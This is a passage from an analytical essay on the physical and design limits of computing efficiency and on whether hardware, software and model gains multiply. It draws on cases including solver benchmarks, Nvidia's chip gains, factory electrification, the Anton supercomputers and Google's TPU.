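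Sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

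This limit applies to arithmetic, and the wires Ho and colleagues considered were mainly those inside the arithmetic unit. By their figures for current hardware, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, and a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore uses more energy than 500 operations. A chip serving one user performs only two operations with each weight it fetches, so even perfect arithmetic circuits would save almost no energy in that case.

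Energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that its electricity over five years would cost about $3,000. Free electricity would have cut the total by 9%. The energy limit matters more if chips become much cheaper or if power runs short.

Other kinds of hardware could pass the 207x. That estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, estimates the room left before Landauer's limit, which only reversible computing could pass. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At Landauer's limit of 3 × 10²⁰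 erasures per joule, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves a factor of about three million.

Physical room is of little use if designers cannot reach it, and they have made only modest gains without better transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used the datasheets of about 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should be because of its transistors alone, then divided its actual gain by that estimate. They call the result the chip specialisation return, and it measures the contribution of better design and programming.

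Chips built to mine Bitcoin became 510 times as fast per unit of area. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307, and specialisation a factor of only 1.7. Graphics processors running video games improved 13x to 16x over several generations, with specialisation contributing at most 1.6x. Moving a task to a new kind of chip brought a large jump, but only once. Specialisation brought a larger gain, up to 6x, for neural networks on reprogrammable chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the youth of the field and expected the gains from specialisation to level off as it matured.

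They also projected how much further each kind of chip could improve once transistors stopped shrinking, which they assumed would happen at the 5-nanometre generation. They estimated that neural networks could still speed up by 2.1x to 3.4x on reprogrammable chips, and graphics processors by 1.4x to 2.5x. The industry has since moved past 5 nanometres, so those figures understate the limits for today's chips. The dependence on transistors is harder to dismiss, although Bitcoin mining is an extreme case because every chip must compute the same fixed function.

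### Models

Fuchs and Wentzlaff could derive limits because they held the computation fixed. They represented a task as a graph of operations. The longest chain of dependent operations sets a minimum time for the task, however many circuits the chip has. Model researchers can replace the whole graph, and nobody has shown how few operations it takes to learn a language or answer a question well, so there is no known minimum amount of computation at the model layer.

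Forethought used the human brain as a reference point. It estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that training GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful in both, training would have to become 100,000 times as efficient to match a person.

Forethought then argued that gains could continue past the level of the human brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be far better, and evolution searches blindly. It added another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve, or a trillionfold gain.

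The first five orders of magnitude are based on something that exists, the brain, though they depend on a rough count of its operations. The rest is judgement, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million. The estimate also concerns training, and a model that takes fewer operations to train may not take fewer to run. The estimate is a reason to think the model layer has much more room than the others, but it isn't a firm upper limit like 100% utilisation.

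### A thousandfold gain in ten years

*AI+HW 2035*, a recent roadmap by Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), aims to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. Its thirty authors, Mirhoseini among them, come from universities and from companies including Nvidia, Google and AMD. The target depends on several of these limits at once, because it combines gains of about 10x from algorithms and models, 20x from better silicon and better use of it, and 5x from the efficiency of whole systems.

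The 20x for silicon is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 207x, and below even the 40x at the low end of their range. It is not far above the recent trend they cite, in which GPU energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. That rate would give 13x in a decade.

Better utilisation may contribute less than the roadmap implies. Chen and colleagues write that deployed systems often run at 5–20% of capacity, and they want at least 60%, which would make the same chips 3x to 12x as fast. But they measure success per joule, and higher utilisation saves less energy than time. Chips spend most of their energy on switching, so idle circuits use relatively little, and a chip that does three times the work in an hour also draws more power.

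The 5x for systems is harder to account for. Reflection would have gained about 1.5x if it had lost no time to failures, restarts or other jobs. Operators can also raise throughput per GPU by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, since the two phases need different resources. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites substantial gains from this. But these gains come largely from better use of the chips, which the 20x already includes, so the 5x and the 20x may partly count the same improvement.

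The 10x figure for models looks low compared with the 280-fold fall in running costs that Lu cites, although cheaper hardware accounts for some of that fall.

None of the known limits rules out the thousandfold target, but the timetable is demanding. Chen and colleagues have high confidence in 100x within five years and moderate confidence in 1,000x within six to ten. At the recent trend, chips would supply 3.6x in the first five years, so models, systems and better utilisation would have to supply the remaining factor of 28. There is also no agreed way to check the result, because the target is measured in "intelligence per joule" and the roadmap defines intelligence loosely, as capability, insight or task performance.

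### How one layer moves another's ceiling

The limits at each layer can multiply to a very large total. Going from an H100 that computes in 16 bits to the limit for 4-bit chips would cut the energy per operation about 3,300-fold, 207x from the chip and 16x from the format. If better models also needed only a tenth of the operations, the total would be 33,000x. Patel's hundredfold gain is therefore well within the physical limits. Multiplication alone would require 4.6x per layer, and even kernels at 21% utilisation could just reach that, since they have 4.8x left in theory.

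Such products are easy to get wrong because a change in one layer can alter the room left in another. Hu's 16-bit run used about 44% of the GPU's 16-bit peak, so better kernels could have made it at most 2.3 times as fast. The MXFP4 recipe reached 86% of the same peak, but a somewhat faster recipe would exceed 100%, because 4-bit arithmetic has a higher peak. If that peak is four times as high, as on the B200, the recipe used about 22% of it. The recipe therefore made the program twice as fast and also increased the room left for better kernels from 2.3x to 4.6x.

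Model researchers can have the same effect without changing the number format. Suppose a design with many experts, like that of DeepSeek-V3, cuts the operations per token to a tenth but lowers utilisation from 40% to 20%. The model runs five times as fast, and the room left for kernels doubles from 2.5x to 5x. But programmers may not be able to use that room. If utilisation fell because the chip now waits for weights to arrive from memory, better arithmetic kernels will not raise it.

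## Did hardware and software gains multiply in earlier computing?

Engineers have been improving both computers and programs for decades, and some have measured how the gains combined. A complete test takes four runs, one for each pairing of the old or new program with the old or new machine. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine and 100 seconds on the new one, while the new program takes 200 seconds on the old machine. The new machine alone gives a 10x speedup, and the new program alone gives 5x. If the new program takes 20 seconds on the new machine, the total speedup is 50x and the gains multiply. A longer time, such as 40 seconds, means the gains overlap, and a shorter time, such as 5 seconds, means they reinforce each other.

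Many published totals are calculated without timing the new program on the old machine. Researchers time the old program on both machines and the new program on the new machine, then multiply the two gains. This always gives the correct total, whether or not the gains are independent. In the 40-second case, the new machine makes the old program 10x faster (1,000 to 100 seconds), and the new program then adds 2.5x (100 to 40). The product, 25x, doesn't show that the new program would have gained 5x on the old machine. A product that matches the total is therefore no evidence that forecasters can multiply gains measured separately.

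### Ten programs for one calculation

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, argue that transistors cannot get much smaller, so further gains will have to come from software, algorithms and chip architecture. Leiserson had already shown his MIT students how large such gains can be. In the lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), he multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on a server with 18 processor cores, and improved the program step by step:

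| Version | What changed | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Total gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Three nested loops | 21,042 | – | 1x | under 0.001% |
| Java | Language compiled while it runs | 2,387 | 8.8x | 9x | 0.007% |
| C | Language compiled in advance | 1,156 | 2.1x | 18x | 0.014% |
| Loop order | Same loops, nested differently | 178 | 6.5x | 118x | 0.09% |
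| Compiler settings | Compiler optimises the code | 54.6 | 3.3x | 385x | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | All 18 cores work at once | 3.04 | 18x | 6,921x | 5.4% |
| Tiling | Work in blocks that suit the cache | 1.79 | 1.7x | 11,772x | 9.2% |
| Divide and conquer | Blocks for every level of cache | 1.30 | 1.4x | 16,197x | 12.6% |
| Automatic vector code | One instruction handles several numbers | 0.70 | 1.9x | 30,272x | 23.5% |
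| Hand-written vector code | Vector instructions chosen by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8x | 53,292x | 41.7% |

The last version was slightly faster than Intel's professional library, which took 0.41 seconds. It ran at 42% of the machine's peak, so any further speedup could be at most 2.4x.

The gains in the table multiply to the total because each is measured against the version before it. In a different order, they would have had different sizes. Loop order matters because a processor fetches memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast cache. In the original order, the innermost loop jumped 4,096 numbers ahead at each step through one matrix and wasted most of each block. In C, changing the order saved 978 of the 1,156 seconds. The Python version took 21,042 seconds, mostly to interpret instructions, so saving the same 978 seconds there would have made it only 1.05x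 faster. By this rough estimate, the move to C and the new loop order would speed up the program by 18x and 1.05x separately, a product of 19x, but together they sped it up by 118x.

Other steps slowed the program until Leiserson made a matching change. When he split the innermost loop across the cores instead of the outermost one, the program took 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as on a single core. The divide-and-conquer version repeatedly splits the matrices into quarters. His first attempt kept splitting down to single numbers and took 94 seconds, about 50 times as long as the tiled version it was meant to replace. When he stopped splitting at blocks of 32 by 32, it took 1.30 seconds and beat the tiled version.

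The software gains also depended on the hardware. On a machine with one core and no vector units, parallel loops and vector code would have given little or no speedup. Without the three steps that added them, the total speedup falls to roughly 900x. The remaining factor of 59 needs both the new hardware and software written for it, since the Python program would have run no faster on 18 cores than on one.

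This kind of dependence became more common after about 2004. Leiserson compares similarly priced Apple computers, whose clock rate rose from 1 megahertz in 1977 to 1.8 gigahertz in 2004. A faster clock speeds up most programs without any change to them, so gains from better programs and better chips could be independent. When clock rates stopped rising, manufacturers added cores and vector units, which help only programs that use them.

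Matrix multiplication is an unusually favourable case, and Leiserson warned his students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere. He and his co-authors later predicted that gains from software and architecture would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest way to run a refinery, when the costs and limits are all linear. Its software has a long commercial history, and Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, summarised the progress between 1988 and 2004. Algorithms became about 3,300x faster and machines about 1,600x, which he multiplied to get 5.28 million. (The printed working has 2,000 in place of 1,600, but the total matches 1,600.)

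Bixby measured the algorithmic gains by comparing versions of the solver CPLEX independently of the machine. He ran three methods on every test problem and counted only the fastest, so the 3,300x speedup applies to a user who always picks the right method. It is also an average, and the gains varied widely between problems. Slides from the solver company Gurobi (2017) describe a production-planning problem with 1.6 million variables. The 1997 version of CPLEX solved it in 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version solved it in 59 seconds. The 2003 version was 43,500x as fast as the oldest version in the comparison.

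People who sell solvers produced some of this evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed and carried out a 21-year comparison of solver releases and had an incentive to show large gains. But the releases can be compared on the same hardware, so the gains are easier to check than most.

Bixby's history gives reasons to doubt that hardware and software gains were independent. He writes that the IBM 360 computers of around 1970 let researchers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. Later, multicore chips favored the barrier method over the older simplex method, because programmers have split the barrier method across many cores very effectively but have had almost no success doing so with simplex. The barrier method is therefore the better choice more and more often on large problems, and its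 measured advantage depends on the machine. Its final step runs on one core and takes a growing share of the time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the gains over the following two decades. They estimated the hardware gain by running the 2000 version of CPLEX on a Pentium III and on a recent Intel i7. The i7 was about 20x as fast on average, with gains ranging from about 15x to more than 45x. In one test, the gain halved when other programs kept the remaining cores busy. They then ran old and new solvers on the i7, again counting the fastest solver for each problem. The new solvers were about 9x as fast for linear programming and about 50x as fast for mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Multiplying these by the 20x hardware gain gives totals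 of about 180x and 1,000x.

Like the example at the start of this section, these totals lack a run of the new software on the old hardware. The new solvers use 64-bit code and recent instructions, so they don't run on the Pentium III, and nobody knows how much they would have gained there. Koch and colleagues compared the old solvers on the old machine with the new solvers on the new one for nine selected problems. The speedups ranged from 33x to 43,725x, with a geometric mean of about 565x. That is the same order of magnitude as 1,000x, but nine hand-picked problems can't show whether the estimate is accurate.

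The largest of those speedups also shows how hardware and software gains can overlap. A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into a tree of smaller ones, called nodes. Extra cores let it work on several nodes at once, while better algorithms reduce the number of nodes. In 2001, one problem took 28,354 nodes and 32 hours. The new solvers needed one node and under three seconds, so extra cores had no other nodes to work on. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms are now to some extent "non-synergistic", though they were not in the past.

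Improvements within the software also interact, sometimes reinforcing each other and sometimes overlapping. If one step removes some variables from a problem, another step can often remove more. But if a developer switches off one feature, the remaining ones often make up part of the loss.

An average speedup also leaves out the problems that only the new solvers could finish, which may be the gain users value most. Of 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day even on the i7, and the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on them. These problems have no true speedup. If a researcher scores each failure as the full time limit, the average speedup is 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues reported 50x for the problems that both generations could solve and listed the others separately. Faster machines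 alone would have helped with few of the failures. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have brought only those within a two-hour limit.

### A complete test with SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new hardware and software. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

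| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers, out of 600 attempts | 158 | 240 |
| Three new solvers, out of 600 attempts | 281 | 573 |
| Any old solver, out of 200 problems | 87 | 124 |
| Any new solver, out of 200 problems | 124 | 198 |

With the old solvers, moving to the new computer multiplied the total number of problems solved by 1.5. On the old computer, moving to the new solvers multiplied it by 1.8. The product of these gains is 2.7x, but the two changes together gave 3.6x. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers succeeds, the product is 2.0x and the combined gain is 2.3x. That combined gain could hardly have been larger, because the new solvers on the new computer solved all but two of the problems.

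Counting solved problems makes gains look as if they reinforce each other even when the speedups simply multiply. Suppose a problem takes 60,000 seconds with an old solver on an old computer, and a new solver and a new computer each give a 20x speedup. Either change alone cuts the time to 3,000 seconds, which is still over the 900-second limit. Both together cut it to 150 seconds, so only the combination solves the problem, even though its 400x speedup is just 20 times 20. The SAT results are therefore consistent both with gains that multiply and with gains that reinforce each other. Deciding between the two would require the running times of individual problems, including those that ran past the limit.

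The results for individual solvers suggest that some software suited one computer better than the other. Among the old solvers, Grasp solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while Siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the 2019 competition winner, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and his colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware played a part.

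AI forecasters cite this experiment to compare the contributions of algorithms and hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that new solvers on old hardware did about as well as old solvers on new hardware, and infers that algorithms contributed as much as hardware. That comparison uses only the two mixed runs, so it can't show whether the gains multiplied, overlapped or reinforced each other.

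### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the performance gains of the company's chips into factors that multiply. According to his slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), the peak rate of a single chip rose about 1,000x in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. In a later talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), he added Blackwell chips, which brought the gain to 5,000x.

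| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | about 13x (implied) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2x | 2x |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | – | 2x |
| Total | 1,000x | 5,000x |

Dally gave no figure for complex instructions in 2026. The 13x is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors, and the 12.5x in the earlier list is exactly what remains after dividing 1,000 by its other factors.

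His own energy figures imply that number formats and complex instructions reinforce each other. Fetching and decoding one instruction, along with its data, costs about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition costs 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices and so performs 64 multiplications and additions for a single overhead of 30 picojoules. If the overhead is the same for 32-bit numbers, each multiplication and addition costs roughly:

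| | One per instruction | 64 per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 34.6 pJ | 5.1 pJ |
| 16-bit | 31.5 pJ | 2.0 pJ |

Halving the bits makes the arithmetic itself about three times as efficient, but with the old instructions the overall gain is only 1.1x because the overhead dominates. The matrix instruction alone gives 6.8x. Multiplying these two gains gives 7.5x, but making both changes together gives about 17.6x, an interaction of +0.85. Most of the benefit of using fewer bits depended on the new instructions, so the split between these two rows of Dally's list is partly arbitrary.

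Users get much less than the full thousandfold gain, and the amount depends on what they run. To get the sparsity factor, a developer must remove two of every four weights and then retrain the model to recover its quality. A developer who skips this gets half the H100's advertised peak, and the gain since 2012 falls to about 500x. The process factor requires the least work from users, because better transistors make the same operations more efficient, but it is one of the smallest factors.

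Even fewer of the listed gains apply to generating text for one user, because memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Complex instructions contribute almost nothing. Smaller formats still help, but going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory traffic only fourfold, whereas Dally's 16x comes from the energy of multiplication. Memory bandwidth rose 17-fold between 2012 and 2022 by Ma and Patterson's figures, so the combined gain for a single user would be about 70x, a fourteenth of the headline number.

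Training and long prompts keep the arithmetic units busier, but programmers need time to exploit a new chip. Dally said that Nvidia had only about a week to prepare its first H100 entry for the industry benchmark MLPerf. Six months of software work then made the same hardware 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A comparison of chips in that first week would have shown well under half of the speed the H100 later reached. A comparison six months later would have counted the software improvements as part of the hardware gain, unless programmers had tuned the older chip as much. Dally's slides show that software alone also sped up the A100, the H100's predecessor, by up to 2.5x.

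Dally's list also differs sharply from the record of Bitcoin chips, where Fuchs and Wentzlaff credited better transistors with most of the gain. Dally attributes 2.5x of the H100's gain to the manufacturing process and 400x to everything else. The main reason for the difference is that neural networks, unlike Bitcoin mining, can tolerate less precise arithmetic. Nvidia could build 8-bit units, but they were useful only because model developers had found ways to keep quality high with 8-bit numbers. Lower precision, the largest factor on the list, is therefore a joint gain of the chip and the model. A forecaster who counts it as hardware progress and then adds quantisation as model progress counts the same gain twice.

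## How large were past jumps that came from redesigning a whole system?

Nvidia changed its number formats and instructions together, but its chips remained GPUs. Engineers have sometimes gone further and rebuilt a whole system around a new component or a single task, and the gains have varied widely. American factories often produced 1.2 to 1.3 times as much with the same machines and workers after they switched to electric motors. Google's first chip for neural networks, the TPU, was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other processors in its data centres. The third Anton supercomputer, built to simulate molecules, did so more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer of its time. The share of each gain that required changing everything at once is harder to establish.

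### Electric motors and the factory floor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

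Manufacturers replaced this system in stages. At first they put an electric motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This suited small workshops and mills some distance from their water wheels, but large plants could still run more cheaply on steam. The next arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a department could shut down when it had no work. In 1893 a South Carolina textile mill received two proposals for large motors to turn the usual shafts. General Electric instead proposed seventeen smaller motors, each driving a group of machines, and won the contract with the most expensive bid. Finally, unit drive gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

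The energy saved was worth little. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of a product's cost, so the total cost fell by less than 1%. Devine estimates that driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, made up less than a tenth of production costs and probably nearer a twentieth. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, even if driving the machines had cost nothing, a factory could have produced only about 1.05 times as much for the same money, and at most 1.11 times.

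A professor of engineering reported in 1901 that factories with electric drive often produced 20–30% more from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Most of the benefit came from being able to rearrange the factory. Without drive shafts, managers could place machines in the order in which the work passed through them and run cranes overhead. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, so factories could save far more on that than on fuel.

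The gains took decades to appear in national statistics. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and about 78% in 1929. Output per hour of work rose 28% in the two decades before 1919 and 72% in the decade after. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years but rose 52% in the same decade.

The economist Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his explanation that owners could not profitably replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for water and steam. Designing the new factories also required architects and engineers with experience of them, and there were few at first. David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), restated his finding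 that the surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive.

Electricity was only part of the reason for that surge. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for three decades and then by more than 5% a year, or 76% over the 1920s. Damron reports that David's 1990 essay and a later study credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth, which would be a gain of about 1.15x to 1.33x. David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, wages rose sharply, and employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. They argue that this reinforced electrification, because stoppages in an electrified plant were costly, which made reliable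 workers more valuable.

Later research also suggests that, during the delay, many factories were waiting for cheap electricity and that redesigning them was less of an obstacle than David thought. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries in large urban counties, some near early hydropower plants, between 1890 and 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920, being close to hydropower had widened the productivity gap between energy-intensive industries and those that used little energy by about 10%. The mix of workers and machinery also changed within ten years. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, the long delay reappeared.

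Fiszbein and colleagues suspect that cheaper energy directly caused much of the gain. That is more plausible for the energy-intensive industries they studied than for Devine's typical factory. Damron's records from North Carolina also suggest other causes. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, and the capital and energy they added explain relatively little of the rise in output per worker.

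To find out whether the gain from motors and layout together exceeded the product of their separate gains, a historian would also need data on factories that adopted the new layout but kept their steam-driven shafts. If shafts made that layout impossible, nearly all of the 20–30% came from the combination, an interaction of about +0.2, which would be a clear case of the complementarity that Milgrom and Roberts describe. The true figure is probably smaller, since David and Wright note that some new methods of moving materials did not need electricity, and that Ford's Highland Park plant, famous for its assembly line, used a mixture of group and unit drive.

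No firm could keep this advantage for long, because anyone could buy motors and Ford openly promoted its methods. In Damron's data, the share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. The industry kept the gain, and output per unit of capital was even higher in 1953.

### Anton's hundredfold lead

A molecular dynamics program predicts how a protein or other molecule moves. At each step, it calculates the forces on every atom and moves each atom slightly, advancing the simulation by a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). One simulated microsecond takes hundreds of millions of steps, and each must finish before the next begins.

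The Japanese institute RIKEN's MDGRAPE-3 machine, completed in 2006, used 4,824 custom chips for only the most demanding part of the simulation, calculating forces, and left the rest to ordinary processors. By Amdahl's law, if calculating forces took 95% of the time on an ordinary computer, such a design could make the simulation at most 20x faster. D. E. Shaw Research therefore moved the whole calculation onto custom chips with their own high-speed network. The first Anton began running in 2008.

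*The Anton 3 ASIC*, a slide deck by Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), shows how physics shaped the third version. The electrical force between two atoms weakens with the square of their distance, while the number of atoms within a given distance grows with its cube. A few neighbours therefore exert strong forces on each atom, and many distant atoms exert weak ones. The designers used large circuits for near pairs and small ones for far pairs, which doubled the number of pairs each unit of chip area could handle.

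They also looked for the bottlenecks that Anton 2 had exposed. Once the machine could quickly calculate the forces between pairs of atoms, it was limited by calculating the forces that hold a molecule's bonds in shape and by sending data between chips. Anton 3 has a dedicated circuit for calculating the bond forces. For communication, it has a separate network along the edge of each chip, data compression designed for molecular dynamics, and a new method of computing interactions.

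| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the design went to the factory | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Manufacturing process | 90 nm | 40 nm | 7 nm |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 31.8 billion |
| Modules for forces between pairs of atoms | 32 | 76 | 528 |
| Highest clock rate | 0.97 GHz | 1.65 GHz | 2.8 GHz |
| Bandwidth between chips (trillion bits a second) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
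| Power per chip | 30 W | 190 W | 360 W |

*Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the Anton 3 machine was about ten times as fast as Anton 2 and over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. These figures imply that Anton 2 was still about ten times as fast as its rivals nine years after its designers finished it. The estimate is rough because the speeds depend on how many atoms a simulation contains. When the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center was preparing to install an Anton 2 in 2016, one of the center's scientists told R&D World that the machine would beat general-purpose machines "by orders of magnitude".

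More and faster circuits could account for most of the tenfold gain from Anton 2 to Anton 3. The new chip has 6.9 times as many pair modules, running at 1.7 times the clock rate, which gives almost 12 times the capacity. An early test fits this explanation. Engineers ran one of the first Anton 3 chips at only 250 MHz, where its pair modules had about 5% more total capacity than Anton 2's at full speed, and it was faster than Anton 2.

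But the redesign may have been necessary to use that capacity. Bandwidth between chips only doubled, while the capacity for calculating forces rose almost twelvefold. Without compression and the new method of computing interactions, the modules would probably have spent much of their time waiting for data. Better communication alone would not have brought a tenfold gain, because Anton 2's modules were too slow. The two changes probably reinforced each other, but Adams and colleagues do not report how the chip performs with only one of them.

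The hundredfold lead over other machines is even harder to divide up. Doing so would require running Anton's algorithms on an ordinary supercomputer, and an ordinary program cannot run on most of Anton's specialised circuits. It is therefore unclear whether the lead exceeds the product of its parts. According to The Next Platform, a small team of just under 40 people designed, built, tested and programmed Anton 3.

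Cerebras has since challenged that lead with a chip from another field, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. It reports that one of these processors outperformed a 512-chip Anton 3 by 20% and used 7% of the power. But Cerebras counts simulation steps per second, and the work in a step depends on which forces the program includes and how many atoms it follows. A fair test would run the same proteins on both machines.

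### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres. They set out to build a chip with ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost, and had it running in the data centres 15 months later. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip.

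The chip has a grid of 65,536 small units at its centre. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The weights stay in place while other data flow through the grid, so the chip reads its memory less often and uses less energy. The engineers left out most of the features that help an ordinary processor run varied programs, such as caches and the ability to reorder instructions. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

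Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. With each network counted equally, the TPU was 14.5 times as fast as an Intel Haswell processor and 13.2 times as fast as one of the two processors on Nvidia's K80 card. Weighting the networks by how much Google used them raised these figures to 29x and 15x. On individual networks, the gain over Haswell ranged from 1.2x to 71x. Performance per watt was 41 to 83 times Haswell's and 25 to 29 times the K80's, excluding the power used by the server that hosts each chip. Including that power lowers the ranges to 17–34x and 14–16x.

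Changes short of a whole-system redesign had brought smaller gains. Moving from the Haswell processor to the K80 made the networks only 1.1x faster on average, or 1.9x when weighted by use. Converting one network to 8-bit arithmetic on Haswell made it about 3.5x faster.

That second result affects the headline comparison because Haswell ran all six networks in floating point, with more bits per number. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that if every network gained 3.5x from the conversion, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would fall from 41–83x to 12–24x. By the same reasoning, its speed advantage would fall from 14.5–29x to about 4–8x.

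The comparison also depends on how quickly users need answers. The developers of a network called MLP0 required 99% of responses to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Haswell and the K80 could reach full speed only by processing large batches, which took too long. The TPU's more predictable timing let it process batches of 200 within the limit.

| Comparison for MLP0 | TPU relative to Haswell | TPU relative to K80 |
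|---|---|---|
| With the 7-millisecond limit | 41x | 17x |
| Without the limit | 21x | 8x |
| Without the limit, if 8-bit arithmetic makes Haswell 3.5x faster | 6x | – |

On this network, the response limit and the number format together account for a factor of about seven in the 41x gain over Haswell. The matrix unit and the rest of the design account for the remaining factor of six. Users needed quick answers, so the TPU's advantage under the response limit was valuable to them, but an operator who processes photographs overnight would not benefit from it.

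The number format and the matrix unit were less separate than even this split implies. The grid of 65,536 8-bit multipliers already occupied a quarter of the chip. Jouppi and colleagues cite figures showing that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier can take six times the area of an 8-bit one, so the same number of them would have needed more space than the whole chip. Google could build such a large grid only because its networks tolerated 8-bit numbers.

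Google mostly left the models out of the redesign, converting existing networks to 8 bits but not otherwise designing them for the TPU. For one image network, about half of the grid's units held no useful weights even when the grid was active. Its developers could have reorganised the network to suit the chip, but they were satisfied because it already ran 70 times as fast as on Haswell.

Jouppi and colleagues also simulated an improved TPU, and this comes closest to a complete test of how two changes combine. Raising the clock rate by half made almost no difference, because memory speed limited most of the networks. Using the K80's type of memory made the chip 2.6x faster on average. Both changes together made it 2.9x faster, at most 1.12 times the product of the separate gains. That excess could be an error, since the simulation's timings were off by about 8% on average. When they weighted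 the networks by use, memory alone gave 3.9x and the faster clock added nothing. In Patel's example, the combined gain would have to be 12.5 times the product.

Nvidia soon narrowed the gap in peak speed. The TPU could perform up to 92 trillion operations a second, 33 times as many as one K80 processor. When Jouppi and colleagues published their results in 2017, about two years after Google deployed the TPU, Nvidia was already selling the P40. Its peak was 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's, although it used several times as much power and was made with a newer manufacturing process. Jouppi and colleagues argued that nobody knew how much of that peak the P40 could deliver within the response-time limits, and that faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed.

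### Redesigns that did not last

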